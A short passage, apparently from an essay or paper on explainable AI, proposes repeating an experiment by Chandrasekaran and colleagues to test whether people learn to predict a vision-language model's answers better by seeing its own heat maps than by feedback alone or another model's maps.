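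Researchers could test this directly by repeating the experiment of Chandrasekaran and colleagues with a current VLM. One group would practise with feedback alone, a second would also see the model's heat maps, and a third would see maps from a different model. If the second group predicted new answers better than both other groups, people would have learned something about that particular model from its maps.
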